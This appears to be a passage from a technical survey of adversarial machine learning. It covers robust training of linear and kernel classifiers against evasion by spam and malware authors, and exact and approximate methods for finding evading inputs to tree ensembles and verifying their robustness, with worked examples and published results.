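Dekel and Shamir's training problem, written out directly, has one constraint per example for every set of features the attacker might remove. With 57 features of equal value and six deletions, that is more than 36 million constraints per example. They use duality to reduce the problem to a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. This program is exact when every value is 0 or 1, and a close approximation otherwise.

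Dekel and Shamir illustrated the method on 1,000 artificial inputs with 20 ordinary features, after flipping 20% of the labels at random. They then added two more features, each an exact copy of the label. When they removed both copies at test time, the SVM mislabelled 47.7% of inputs, little better than guessing, because it had relied almost entirely on the copies. The new method mislabelled 22%, close to the 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable. However, they had specified which two features were the most valuable.

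In a harder test on email and digits, a simulated attacker deleted the most useful features of each input. The linear program again had a lower error than the SVM, as did a faster variant based on the perceptron, which processes one example at a time and adjusts its weights after each error. The linear program also did better than Globerson and Roweis's classifier in a repeat of their random-deletion tests.

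In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues extend the approach to any set of changes for which a program can find the worst one. For a fixed change, the loss is a convex function of the weights. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these functions, so it is also convex. Every local minimum of the training problem is therefore a global minimum, however irregular the set of changes is.

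They used this freedom to model a spammer who can multiply the counts of up to K words by any factor within a range, and so can remove words or add more copies of words already present. They trained three filters on 4,000 emails with more than 200,000 features and tested them on 7,500 others.

| Change anticipated in training | Accuracy on new mail |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary hinge loss) | 74.75% |
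| Up to 14 words deleted | 81.73% |
| Up to 10 word counts multiplied by 0.5 to 8 | 83.71% |

The test measured accuracy on new mail, without a simulated attack. The gain of 9 percentage points therefore shows that the filter is more accurate on mail that differs from its training data, but not how many words a spammer would have to change to evade it.

### Spreading the weights evenly

A simpler defence is to limit the size of every weight, without modelling particular deletions. If features are yes-or-no values, changing m of them lowers the score by at most m times the largest absolute weight. To lower the score by 5, an attacker needs at least two changes if the largest absolute weight is 2.5, but at least ten if it is 0.5.

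Feature reweighting, which Kołcz and Teo proposed in 2009, evens out the weights by rescaling the inputs. If a feature's values shrink by a factor of 10, its weight must be 10 times larger to have the same effect, which makes the squared penalty on it 100 times larger. The learner therefore shifts some of the weight to other features.

Another method trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples and features, then averages their outputs. Averaging linear scores gives another linear score, with averaged weights, so the combined classifier is as fast as a single one. Some of the subsets leave out features that would otherwise dominate, so the classifiers trained on them have to use other features.

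*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) compares averaging with an SVM trained in the ordinary way, except that each weight must stay between a lower and an upper bound. After each training step, the program moves any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound. The bounds can differ between features, so a designer can allow larger weights on features that are hard to fake.

The test used Drebin, a detector for malicious Android apps that relies on a linear SVM. Its features include the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The dataset had 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, and the experiment kept the 10,000 most informative features. The attacker knew the weights and changed the features with the largest weights first, but could not remove entries from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Each detector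 used a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps.

| Detector | Largest absolute weight (average) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 2.5 | Detection fell to 60% after 2 changes |
| Average of 50 SVMs | About 1 | Less robust than the bounded SVM, and the best detector without an attack (over 96%) |
| SVM with bounded weights | 0.5 | Detection fell to 60% after 15 changes |

The bounded SVM withstood 7.5 times as many changes as the ordinary one, though its detection rate without an attack was slightly lower. A commercial obfuscation program that disguised the apps without targeting a particular detector had much less effect, and detection never fell below 90%. The improvement therefore matters mainly against an attacker who knows or can estimate the weights.

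None of this proves that a particular app is safe from evasion. *Feature Partition Aggregation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) provides such proofs by dividing the features into separate groups, training one model on each group and having the models vote. Since each feature belongs to only one group, changing it can alter at most one vote. If 25 models vote 19 to 6 for "malicious", six changes can at worst reduce the result to 13 to 12, so the attacker needs at least seven. The guarantee holds for changes of any size and for any type of model. The drawback is that each model receives only a small part of the input.

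### Putting an Lp attacker inside the loss

Deletion and bounded weights suit attackers who change a few features. For an attacker with an Lp budget ε, the distance formula for linear classifiers gives the worst-case loss directly. The strongest change within the budget lowers y·g(x) by ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is again the dual norm of the weights. The largest hinge loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖_q).

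The learner can minimise the sum of these losses without generating any attacks, because the formula already accounts for the strongest one. The same substitution works for every loss that falls as y·g(x) rises. For logistic regression, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−y·g(x) + ε‖w‖_q)). Minimising the worst-case loss in this way is the simplest form of adversarial training. For deep networks, the worst-case loss has no such formula, so training has to approximate it by running an attack on every example.

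In the earlier example with w = (3, −1, 0.5), a malicious input scored 3, above the 1 needed for zero loss. For an L∞ budget of 0.5, the added term is 0.5 · 4.5 = 2.25, so the worst-case loss is 1 − 3 + 2.25 = 0.25. The attack cannot change the label, but it can lower the score to 0.75. This is less than 1, so training would still favour weights that raise it.

If attackers change only malicious inputs, the learner adds ε‖w‖_q to the losses on malicious examples and leaves the losses on benign ones unchanged. Malicious examples then have to score at least 1 + ε‖w‖_q, and benign ones at most −1. Brückner and Scheffer's game between a filter and a spammer has similar uneven margins. The larger margin for malicious examples tends to move the boundary towards the benign ones, so a spam filter trained this way may block more legitimate mail.

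### When an ordinary SVM is already robust

The term ε‖w‖_q looks like the weight penalty that SVMs have anyway. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that the two are exactly the same under certain conditions. They consider an attacker who has a single budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples in any way, so that

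‖δ₁‖_p + ‖δ₂‖_p + … + ‖δ_m‖_p ≤ c.

If no linear classifier labels every training example correctly, then for any w and b the worst total hinge loss equals

c‖w‖_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ)).

Minimising the loss under attack is then equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. For L2 changes this is in effect the standard SVM, since penalising ‖w‖₂ or its square gives the same solutions if the penalty's strength is adjusted to match.

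The proof has two parts. First, changing one example by ‖δᵢ‖_p raises its loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖_p · ‖w‖_q, so all the changes together add at most c‖w‖_q. Second, the attacker can always reach this limit. Because the data are not separable, every classifier mislabels some example, whose loss is already positive. If the attacker uses the whole budget on that example, its loss rises by exactly c‖w‖_q.

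The second part fails if the classifier gets every example right by a wide enough margin, because the first units of change then reduce the margin without causing any loss. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the loss under attack, and the two training problems can have different solutions.

The equality also fails when each example has its own budget. Suppose ‖w‖_q = 1 and y·g(x) is 2, 0.5 and −0.5 for three training examples.

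| Attack | Losses of the three examples | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2 |
| One shared budget of 1 | 0, 0.5, 2.5 | 3 |
| A budget of 1 for each example | 0, 1.5, 2.5 | 4 |

The shared budget adds exactly c‖w‖_q = 1. With separate budgets, a penalty of 1 for each example would give a total of 5, but the first example is far enough from the boundary that its change adds no loss. The effective penalty therefore depends on how many examples are close to the boundary, and it changes as the weights change. If every example is further than ε from the boundary and scores high enough, training with separate budgets reaches zero loss and stops changing the weights, whereas an ordinary penalty would keep pushing them down.

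This difference limits what the theorem implies about evasion. A spammer who can change one message by ε can usually change every message by ε, as separate budgets allow. A shared budget of 100 across 10,000 training messages allows an average change of only 0.01 per message. An ordinary SVM is therefore robust in the theorem's sense but may still be easy to evade. A shared budget large enough to change every message by ε would overstate the attacker's power, because the attacker could use all of it on one message.

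Xu and colleagues use the theorem for a different purpose, to explain why penalised SVMs perform well on data they have not seen. They treat new inputs as slightly displaced copies of the training examples. A shared budget is reasonable for that purpose, because random differences between two samples are unlikely to be at their worst for every example at once. Xu and colleagues also suggest choosing the penalty by splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring how the two differ.

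### Matching the penalty to the attack

The distance measure used to limit the attacker determines which norm of the weights matters, whether the budget is shared or separate. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) use Xu and colleagues' result to work out the best penalty for each attack.

| Attacker's distance | Penalty on the weights | Typical result |
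|---|---|---|
| L1: large changes to a few features | L∞: the largest weight | Many weights of equal size |
| L2: moderate changes to many features | L2: the length of w | The standard SVM |
| L∞: small changes to every feature | L1: the sum of the absolute weights | Sparse weights, most of them zero |

An attacker trying to evade a malware detector wants to change as few features as possible, which is a reason to bound the detector's weights. No single penalty is best against every attacker.

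An example shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose an input has 100 features between −1 and 1. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, and each of the other 99 equals a tenth of the label. A sparse classifier uses only the first feature, with a weight of 1. An evenly weighted classifier gives all 100 features a weight of 1, so its score has magnitude 1 + 99 · 0.1 = 10.9.

| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Sparse classifier | Even classifier |
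|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 10.9 by the formula |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.109 |
| Number of features to change within the allowed range | 1 | 10 |

The even classifier is about ten times as robust as the other to an L1 attack but about a tenth as robust to an L∞ attack. Each weak feature adds 0.1 to the classifier's score but gives the L∞ attacker another unit of weight to exploit. If all 100 features were as informative as the first, the two classifiers would be equally robust to the L∞ attack.

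Sparsity can also come from the data rather than the weights. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, keep only the most important components of each input before classifying it. Many natural signals need only a few components when represented in a suitable basis, so this removes little of the signal but most of a small change spread across the whole input. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proves that if K of N components matter and the weights are drawn at random, the defence will, with high probability, reduce the effect of an L∞ attack to roughly K/N of its original size.

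Using fewer features makes a spam filter easier to evade. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* demonstrates severe shortcomings of feature reduction when an attacker can respond to it. A filter that counts fewer words ignores more synonyms, which the attacker can substitute for the words it does count.

Designers still have practical reasons to want sparse weights, which save memory and time on small devices and make decisions easier to explain. Demontis and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that they call the octagonal penalty,

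(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞,

where a larger ρ gives more even weights and a smaller one gives sparser weights. They tested it with four other SVMs on spam and malicious PDF files, training on 500 examples from each collection. The attacker could change words in the spam messages but only add keywords to the PDFs. The SVM with the L∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly, as the theory predicts. The octagonal version was reasonably robust and used far fewer features.

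They also measured how evenly each classifier spread its weights:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (n‖w‖∞),

where n is the number of features. E is 1 if all weights are equally large and 1/n if only one is not zero. For w = (3, −1, 0.5), it is 4.5/(3 · 3) = 0.5. On the PDF files, however, the octagonal SVM had a lower E than the standard SVM and was still harder to evade. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot exploit a large malicious weight, because lowering the score through that feature would mean removing a keyword. What matters is how large the benign weights are, and E mixes the two together.

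### Robust training with kernels

A kernel SVM is linear in the space defined by its kernel, so Xu and colleagues' theorem applies there almost unchanged. If the attacker can move training points by a total of c in kernel space, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖_H, where ‖w‖_H is the length of the weight vector in that space. But a real attacker changes the input, so the guarantee is useful only if small changes to the input cause small moves in kernel space.

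For an RBF kernel, the distance between the images of x and x + δ is

√(2 − 2·exp(−γ‖δ‖²)),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change. An L2 ball around the input therefore maps into a ball in kernel space, and a classifier that withstands every move within the larger ball also withstands every change to the input within the smaller one. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs.

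The two-point classifier from the earlier gradient example shows how this works. It has support vectors at (0, 0) and (2, 0), with γ = 0.5, and gives the input (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.69. In kernel space, w has length √(2 − 2e⁻²) ≈ 1.32, so the input is 0.69/1.32 ≈ 0.53 from the boundary. Solving the distance formula for ‖δ‖ shows that no L2 change shorter than about 0.55 can flip the label. Moving the input 0.69 straight to the right does flip it, so the guarantee is fairly tight in this case.

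It is not exact because most points in the kernel-space ball do not correspond to any input. The attacker cannot reach these points, but a learner who prepares for the whole ball must allow for them. The ball needed to cover a given input change also grows as the kernel becomes narrower. An input change of length 0.1 moves the point in kernel space by 0.10 when γ = 0.5 and by 0.89 when γ = 50, out of a maximum distance of 1.41. For weights of the same length, a narrow kernel therefore gives a much weaker guarantee, even though Han and Rubinstein found that narrow kernels made gradient descent fail more often.

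The exact equality between robustness and the penalty also does not hold for RBF kernels. Xu and colleagues point out that such a kernel can always separate the training data, which violates the theorem's condition, so the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖_H is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Methods that limit individual weights cannot be applied directly to a kernel SVM, because it has no separate weight for each input feature. Globerson and Roweis face the same difficulty, since deleting a feature changes the kernel values. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* suggests computing an explicit approximation to the kernel space and then training a linear classifier with bounded weights on it. The bounds would limit the influence of each new coordinate, but one change to the input can alter many coordinates at once.

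Teo and colleagues avoid working in kernel space by choosing the worst input from a list of altered versions. They trained RBF classifiers on 10 to 50 images of each handwritten digit and allowed for 20 changes, including shifts of one or two pixels, rotations of 10 degrees and slight stretching. At each step, the program applies the changes to an example and adds the most harmful version to the training problem. The resulting classifiers made significantly fewer errors on ordinary test images than a standard SVM. An SVM trained on all the altered images in advance improved by a similar amount, but had about twice as many support vectors, which makes it slower to use. The approach works when the list of changes is short. To cover every change within an Lp ball, the program would have to solve the evasion problem for a curved boundary at each step, and gradient descent can miss the worst case.

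### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust training can reduce accuracy on unchanged inputs when the most accurate features are also the easiest to alter. Suppose feature A always has the correct sign but a size of only 0.2, while feature B has a size of 1 but the wrong sign for 10% of inputs. A classifier scores each input as w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B, with positive weights. It labels every unchanged input correctly if w_B is less than 0.2·w_A, because A then outweighs B whenever they disagree.

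Now let an L∞ attacker change both features by up to ε. No classifier of this form can protect the 10% of inputs on which B is wrong once ε exceeds 0.2. To protect the other 90%, it needs

w_B(1 − ε) > w_A(ε − 0.2).

For ε = 0.3, this requires w_B to be more than about 0.14·w_A. A value of 0.17·w_A meets both conditions, so one classifier can be 100% accurate without an attack and 90% accurate under one. The conditions begin to conflict at ε = 1/3. For ε = 0.5, w_B has to exceed 0.6·w_A, which violates the first condition. The designer must then choose between a classifier that is 100% accurate without an attack but 0% accurate under one, and a classifier that is 90% accurate in both cases.

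The bounded SVM's loss of accuracy on unmodified apps also varied between experiments. It lost little in the original Android test, partly because its designers favoured ordinary detection when choosing the bounds: they maximised the detection rate without an attack plus one hundredth of the average rate under simulated attacks. When *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) reimplemented the method, the bounded SVM performed visibly worse than the ordinary one on unmodified apps. The study attributes part of the loss to the defence and part to a training procedure that converged less well.

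In contrast, the filters of Globerson and Roweis and of Teo and colleagues were more accurate than an ordinary SVM even without a simulated attack. Their training sets were small or their test mail differed from the training mail, and relying on a few words is unreliable in those conditions. Robust training is more likely to reduce accuracy when the training data are plentiful and representative, because the strongest features are then the best guide to unchanged inputs.

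Training also cannot make up for features that an attacker can change freely. In the Android experiments, an attacker who imitated benign apps and could change many features produced malicious apps with almost the same recorded features as benign ones. Any classifier that uses those features must then either let the malicious apps through or block the benign ones too.

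## How is the closest evading input for a tree ensemble computed exactly?

A tree ensemble's score is constant inside each box of inputs that reach the same leaves, so gradient descent does not work on it. Exact methods compare the boxes instead, which is possible because there are only finitely many and the distance from an input to a box is easy to calculate.

### A single tree

A leaf box gives each feature a range of allowed values. Under any Lp distance, the shortest way to move an input into the box is to shift each out-of-range value to the nearer end of its range and leave the others unchanged. The input's robustness radius is the distance to the nearest leaf box with the other label. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show that a single pass through the tree can find this radius in time proportional to the number of nodes.

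Suppose tree A has three leaves, and the attacker wants to send the input (0.8, 0.4).

| Leaf | Box | Value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | x₁ < 0.5 | −2 | Lower x₁ by 0.3 |
| A2 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ < 0.65 | +2 | None |
| A3 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.65 | −1 | Raise x₂ by 0.25 |

The input starts in A2, which is malicious. A3 is the nearer of the two benign leaves, so the radius is 0.25. (To enter A1, the input has to go very slightly below 0.5. The distances here ignore that last step.)

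### Why several trees are harder

A second tree, B, has the value −1 if x₁ < 0.7 (leaf B1) and +1.5 otherwise (leaf B2). The ensemble's score is the sum of the two trees' values.

| Leaves reached | Score | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and B2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 and B1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| A3 and B2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| A3 and B1 | −2 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
| A1 and B1 | −3 | −0.3 | 0 |

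The sixth combination, A1 and B2, is impossible because x₁ cannot be both below 0.5 and at least 0.7. Raising x₂ by 0.25 was enough to evade tree A alone, but the ensemble still gives that input a score of 0.5.

Two combinations are benign, and which one is closer depends on how distance is measured. Reaching A1 and B1 requires changing one feature by 0.3, which is the smaller change under L0 and L1. Reaching A3 and B1 requires changing both features, for an L1 distance of 0.35, but it is the smaller change under L2 (0.27) and L∞ (0.25).

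Checking every combination of leaves, one from each tree, is impractical for a real ensemble. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰ combinations, although many of them are impossible. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding the closest evading input is NP-hard. Deciding whether any evading input exists within a given distance is NP-complete.

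Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "u or not v or w". The proof turns each variable into a feature and each clause into a tree of depth at most 3, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The ensemble gives the positive label only if every tree outputs 1. An attacker who starts from an input with the negative label can therefore change the label only by finding an assignment that satisfies every clause. The proof sets no limit on the size of the change, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to satisfy many small trees at once.

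### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which a general-purpose solver can solve. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) say in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that this is still the most frequently used method for attacking tree ensembles and checking their robustness.

The program has one yes-or-no variable for each distinct test in the ensemble, even if several trees use the same test. The example has three:

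- p₁ is 1 if x₁ < 0.5.
- p₂ is 1 if x₁ < 0.7.
- p₃ is 1 if x₂ < 0.65.

Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. These variables are a₁, a₂ and a₃ for tree A, and b₁ and b₂ for tree B. The constraints are as follows.

1. **Order of thresholds:** p₁ ≤ p₂, because a value below 0.5 is also below 0.7.
2. **One leaf per tree:** a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1.
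3. **Paths in tree A:** a₁ ≤ p₁, a₂ ≤ 1 − p₁, a₂ ≤ p₃, a₃ ≤ 1 − p₁ and a₃ ≤ 1 − p₃.
4. **Paths in tree B:** b₁ ≤ p₂ and b₂ ≤ 1 − p₂.
5. **Misclassification:** −2a₁ + 2a₂ − a₃ − b₁ + 1.5b₂ ≤ 0.

The path constraints allow a leaf to be active only if every test on the way to it has the outcome that leads there. The last constraint requires the total score to be benign.

The objective adds a distance for each threshold the input crosses. Crossing 0.7 from 0.8 adds 0.1 to the L1 distance, and continuing to 0.5 adds another 0.2. Raising x₂ to 0.65 sets p₃ to 0 and adds 0.25.

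| Distance | What the solver minimises |
|---|---|
| L0 | p₂ + (1 − p₃) |
| L1 | 0.1p₂ + 0.2p₁ + 0.25(1 − p₃) |
| L2, squared | 0.01p₂ + 0.08p₁ + 0.0625(1 − p₃) |
| L∞ | B, where B ≥ 0.1p₂, B ≥ 0.3p₁ and B ≥ 0.25(1 − p₃) |

Moving the feature all the way to 0.5 contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the L2 objective, including the 0.01 from crossing 0.7. In the L0 objective, only the first threshold crossed on a feature adds to the total, because further movement changes the same feature.

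The 2015 version of the program instead uses a continuous variable for each feature's new value, and inequalities link these variables to the tests. This makes the L2 objective quadratic and harder to minimise. With weights on the thresholds, all four objectives are linear.

For trees of depth at most J, the size of the program grows in proportion to the number of trees times 2^J. Kantchelian and colleagues' formula gives at most 32,568 variables and 111,569 constraints for 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 784 features. They report solving times between a few seconds and 30 minutes with Gurobi, a commercial solver. They also give a faster attack that is not guaranteed to find the closest input.

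### How the solver proves that nothing is closer

A solver usually begins by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, called the relaxation, whose minimum is never higher than the true one. In the example with L1 distance, the relaxation sets p₂ = 1 and p₁ = 0.25. This describes an imaginary input that is a quarter in leaf A1 and three quarters in leaf A2, with a total score of exactly 0. The relaxation's minimum is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, half the true minimum.

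The solver then picks a fractional variable and tries both of its possible values. If p₁ = 1, the best solution reaches A1 and B1, with an objective value of 0.3. If p₁ = 0, the relaxation's minimum is about 0.18, which is below 0.3, so the solver has to split this case again. With p₃ = 1, no benign combination is left, and with p₃ = 0, the only one has a value of 0.35. This proves that 0.3 is the minimum without listing every combination.

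The solver can discard cases sooner when the relaxation's minimum is close to the true one. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees*, show that earlier formulations can produce fractional solutions even for a single tree. They propose a formulation that avoids this for a single tree but not, in general, for an ensemble.

### How boosted trees compare with other classifiers

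Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare boosted trees with five other classifiers. The task was to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. Each image had 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They tuned every model for accuracy alone and attacked 100 test images that all six models labelled correctly.

| Classifier | How they measured distances | Robustness |
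|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth up to 4) | Exactly, except for L2 | Lowest for every distance |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | Exactly | Lower than with an L2 penalty |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | Exactly | Higher than with an L1 penalty |
| Convex polytope machine | Exactly, except for L2 | Similar to the neural network |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | Gradient attack, no L0 test | Similar to the convex polytope machine |
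| SVM, RBF kernel | Gradient attack, no L0 test | Apparently the highest |

The convex polytope machine takes the highest of 30 linear scores for each class and compares the two results. It, the boosted trees and the SVM had about the same test error, the lowest of the six models. The logistic regressions were far less accurate, yet harder to evade than the boosted trees. For half the images, changing 8 pixels or fewer was enough to evade the boosted trees, while evading the convex polytope machine took about twice as many. The 2015 comparison did not include random forests.

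For L2, the solver always reached its one-hour limit on the boosted trees, so it gave only an upper bound on their robustness. That bound is still low enough to rank them below logistic regression, whose distances are exact. The gradient attack also gives only upper bounds for the neural network and the SVM, and the true distances could be much smaller. The SVM's first place is especially uncertain because Han and Rubinstein found that gradient descent can fail on narrow kernels.

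The ranking also depends on how each model was trained. Chen and colleagues measured exact L∞ distances for two boosted tree ensembles on the same pair of digits. The average distance was 0.057, or about 15 of 255 grey levels, for an ordinary ensemble and 0.313, more than five times as large, for one trained to resist attack. The low robustness in Kantchelian and colleagues' test therefore reflects ordinary boosting rather than a limit of tree ensembles in general.

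Robustness under one distance does not imply robustness under the others. When Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on L0 attacks, the median number of pixels an attacker had to change rose from 8 to 30, but the new model was easier to evade under L1, L2 and L∞. Ranking models by overall robustness would require assuming which distance attackers care about and, for tabular data with mixed feature types, how the features should be scaled.

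### Leaf boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues turn verification into a graph problem. They fix an L∞ budget ε and draw a point for every leaf whose box the attacker can reach within it. They join two points with a line if their leaves' boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the graph is multipartite, with one group of points per tree. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other, so with K trees, a clique of K points contains one leaf from each tree.

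Every such clique corresponds to a real input, because boxes that overlap in pairs also have a region common to all of them. Each box covers an interval of values for each feature. If every two intervals for a feature overlap, the highest lower end is below the lowest upper end, and the values between them belong to every interval. Under L∞, the budget is also a box, so the common region contains an input the attacker can reach. Verifying a malicious input requires proving that every clique has a positive total score.

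In the two-tree example, an input changed within a budget of 0.2 can reach only leaf A2 in tree A, but it can reach both leaves in tree B. The lowest possible score is 2 − 1 = 1, so no change within the budget evades the ensemble. A budget of 0.28 also makes A3 reachable. A3 overlaps B1, and their combined score is −2, so an evading input exists.

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes time of the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The problem is manageable with very few trees or very few features. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each and two features, (2Kn)^d is about 10 million. For the same trees with 784 features, both formulas give limits too large to be useful.

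For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the attacker's score instead of the exact minimum. The simplest version adds up the lowest reachable leaf value in each tree. This sum may be lower than any score an attacker can achieve, because the chosen leaves may not overlap. Merging trees in small groups improves the bound. The program lists every combination of overlapping leaves within a group, treats each combination as a leaf of a single larger tree, and adds up the lowest values again. Merging all the trees would give the exact answer, but the number of combinations usually becomes too large first. If the bound is positive, the input is safe; otherwise, the answer is unknown. Repeating the test with ten different budgets gives a lower limit on the robustness radius.

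They compared this method with the exact program and its relaxation on nine public datasets, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. These are some of the results for ordinary boosted trees, with average times per input.

| Dataset | Exact radius | Time | Relaxation | Chen and colleagues' limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
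| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.6 s |
| Digits, all ten | 0.011 | 6 min | 0.003 | 0.011 | 5 s |
| Higgs boson data | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

The relaxation took almost as long as the exact program in most of these cases and gave a much lower limit. Merging trees was far faster and usually gave a limit close to the exact value. For a robustly trained ensemble with 200 trees, merging took 12.6 seconds per image and proved that 78% of test digits were safe from L∞ changes of up to 0.2, while the exact program took about 10 minutes per image.

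The same experiments show that an attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. On web spam, an attack that used only the ensemble's labels found evading inputs at an average distance of 0.027, about 35 times the exact average distance to the closest evading input.

### Searching the most promising combinations first

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes three weaknesses of merging trees. Each round of merging takes much more computation than the last, so the method often stops after a few rounds. Most of the computation goes to combinations of leaves that do not affect the bound. Unless the method runs to completion, it gives only a bound and no evading input. The paper's program, Veritas, instead chooses one leaf at a time and always extends the most promising partial combination.

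To find the lowest score for a malicious input, Veritas adds two numbers for each partial combination:

- the total value of the leaves chosen so far, and
- the lowest value in each remaining tree among leaves that overlap all the chosen ones.

The second number is a best case for the attacker, because the leaves it counts need not overlap each other. The sum is therefore never higher than the score of any complete combination that starts with the same leaves.

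With a budget of 0.28 in the example, a combination that starts with A3 can score no lower than −1 − 1 = −2, and one that starts with A2 can score no lower than 2 − 1 = 1. Veritas continues with A3 and adds B1, which gives a complete combination that scores −2. It can stop there because no combination that starts with A2 can score that low.

Even when the search is unfinished, no attack can reach a score below the lowest estimate among the partial combinations, so the input is safe if that estimate is above 0. Veritas can also give the optimistic part of the estimate less weight, which makes it complete a combination sooner. The resulting input may not have the lowest possible score, but it evades the ensemble if its score is negative.

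Devos and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST digits, using boosted ensembles with 50 trees of depth 5. They limited each calculation to 10 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory. Veritas gave a better bound on the score in all 12,600 calculations, which raised the lower limit on the distance to the closest evading input in 15.5% of the searches. In 99% of cases, Veritas proved that its distance was optimal. It usually reached the other method's best bound sooner, and in 59% of the calculations it was more than 1,000 times faster.

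A harder test was to find the highest score an ensemble could give under randomly chosen limits on the features. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 8. Veritas solved three to five times as many of these problems exactly, and it still gave usable bounds for ensembles too large to solve exactly. Verifying one input within a small budget is generally easier, because inputs within that budget can't reach most leaves.

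Other verifiers adapt tools from logic and software checking. Several groups have translated the trees, the budget and the wrong label into logical conditions and inequalities, then used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to determine whether they can all be true at once. Silva, by Ranzato and Zanella, uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a whole set of inputs through the classifier at once, as does their SVM verifier SAVer. VoTE, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, lists every combination of leaves and checks each one. This lets it test many properties, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Devos and colleagues did not include Silva or VoTE in their comparison because neither estimates the distance to the closest evading input.

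### Attacking many inputs on the same ensemble

Measuring robust accuracy means solving almost the same problem thousands of times. Cascioli and colleagues found that evading inputs for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. In two of their datasets, handwritten digits and web spam, fewer than 10% of the features were each changed in more than 5% of evading inputs.

The method first attacks up to 500 inputs and counts which features change most often. It then fixes the other features at their original values, which removes every branch the input can no longer reach. Any evading input for the reduced ensemble also evades the full one. If the reduced search finds nothing, an evading input that changes one of the fixed features might still exist. The fast version stops there, and missed 6.4% of evading inputs on average. The other version searches the full ensemble whenever the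 reduced search fails, so it keeps the original method's guarantees.

They tested both versions on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features. These are the times the original methods needed for 10,000 inputs, with a limit of one minute per input and six hours in total.

| Method | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 8 minutes to 3.7 hours | 2.7 hours to over 6 hours |
| Veritas | 6 seconds to 12 minutes | 1 minute to 3 hours |

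Random forests were much harder to attack than boosted trees, and the mixed-integer program ran out of time on six of the ten datasets. On XGBoost models, the version that keeps the guarantee made the program 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast, and the fast version made it 2.4 to 6.6 times as fast. The largest speedup in any test was a factor of 36, for the fast version of Veritas on a random forest.

The reduced search is guaranteed to find an evading input within the budget if the full search can find one. This is enough to measure robust accuracy but not the robustness radius, because the reduced search may return an input that is not the closest. A smaller change to one of the fixed features might also have worked.

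Running times vary so much between ensembles that a single figure means little. On Higgs boson data, the mixed-integer program took 68 minutes per input in Chen and colleagues' experiment and about 1.3 seconds in Cascioli and colleagues'. The two studies used different models, and only Cascioli and colleagues limited each search to a minute.

Better formulations could also make the exact program faster. *A Reciprocity Between Tree Ensemble Optimization and Multilinear Optimization* (Kim, Richard and Tawarmalani, 2025) derives formulations that outperform existing ones on transport problems whose costs come from tree ensembles. Those problems are not evasion attacks, so the size of any gain for attackers or verifiers is unknown. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) instead trains ensembles that are easy to verify.

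## How do fast attacks find evading inputs for large tree ensembles?

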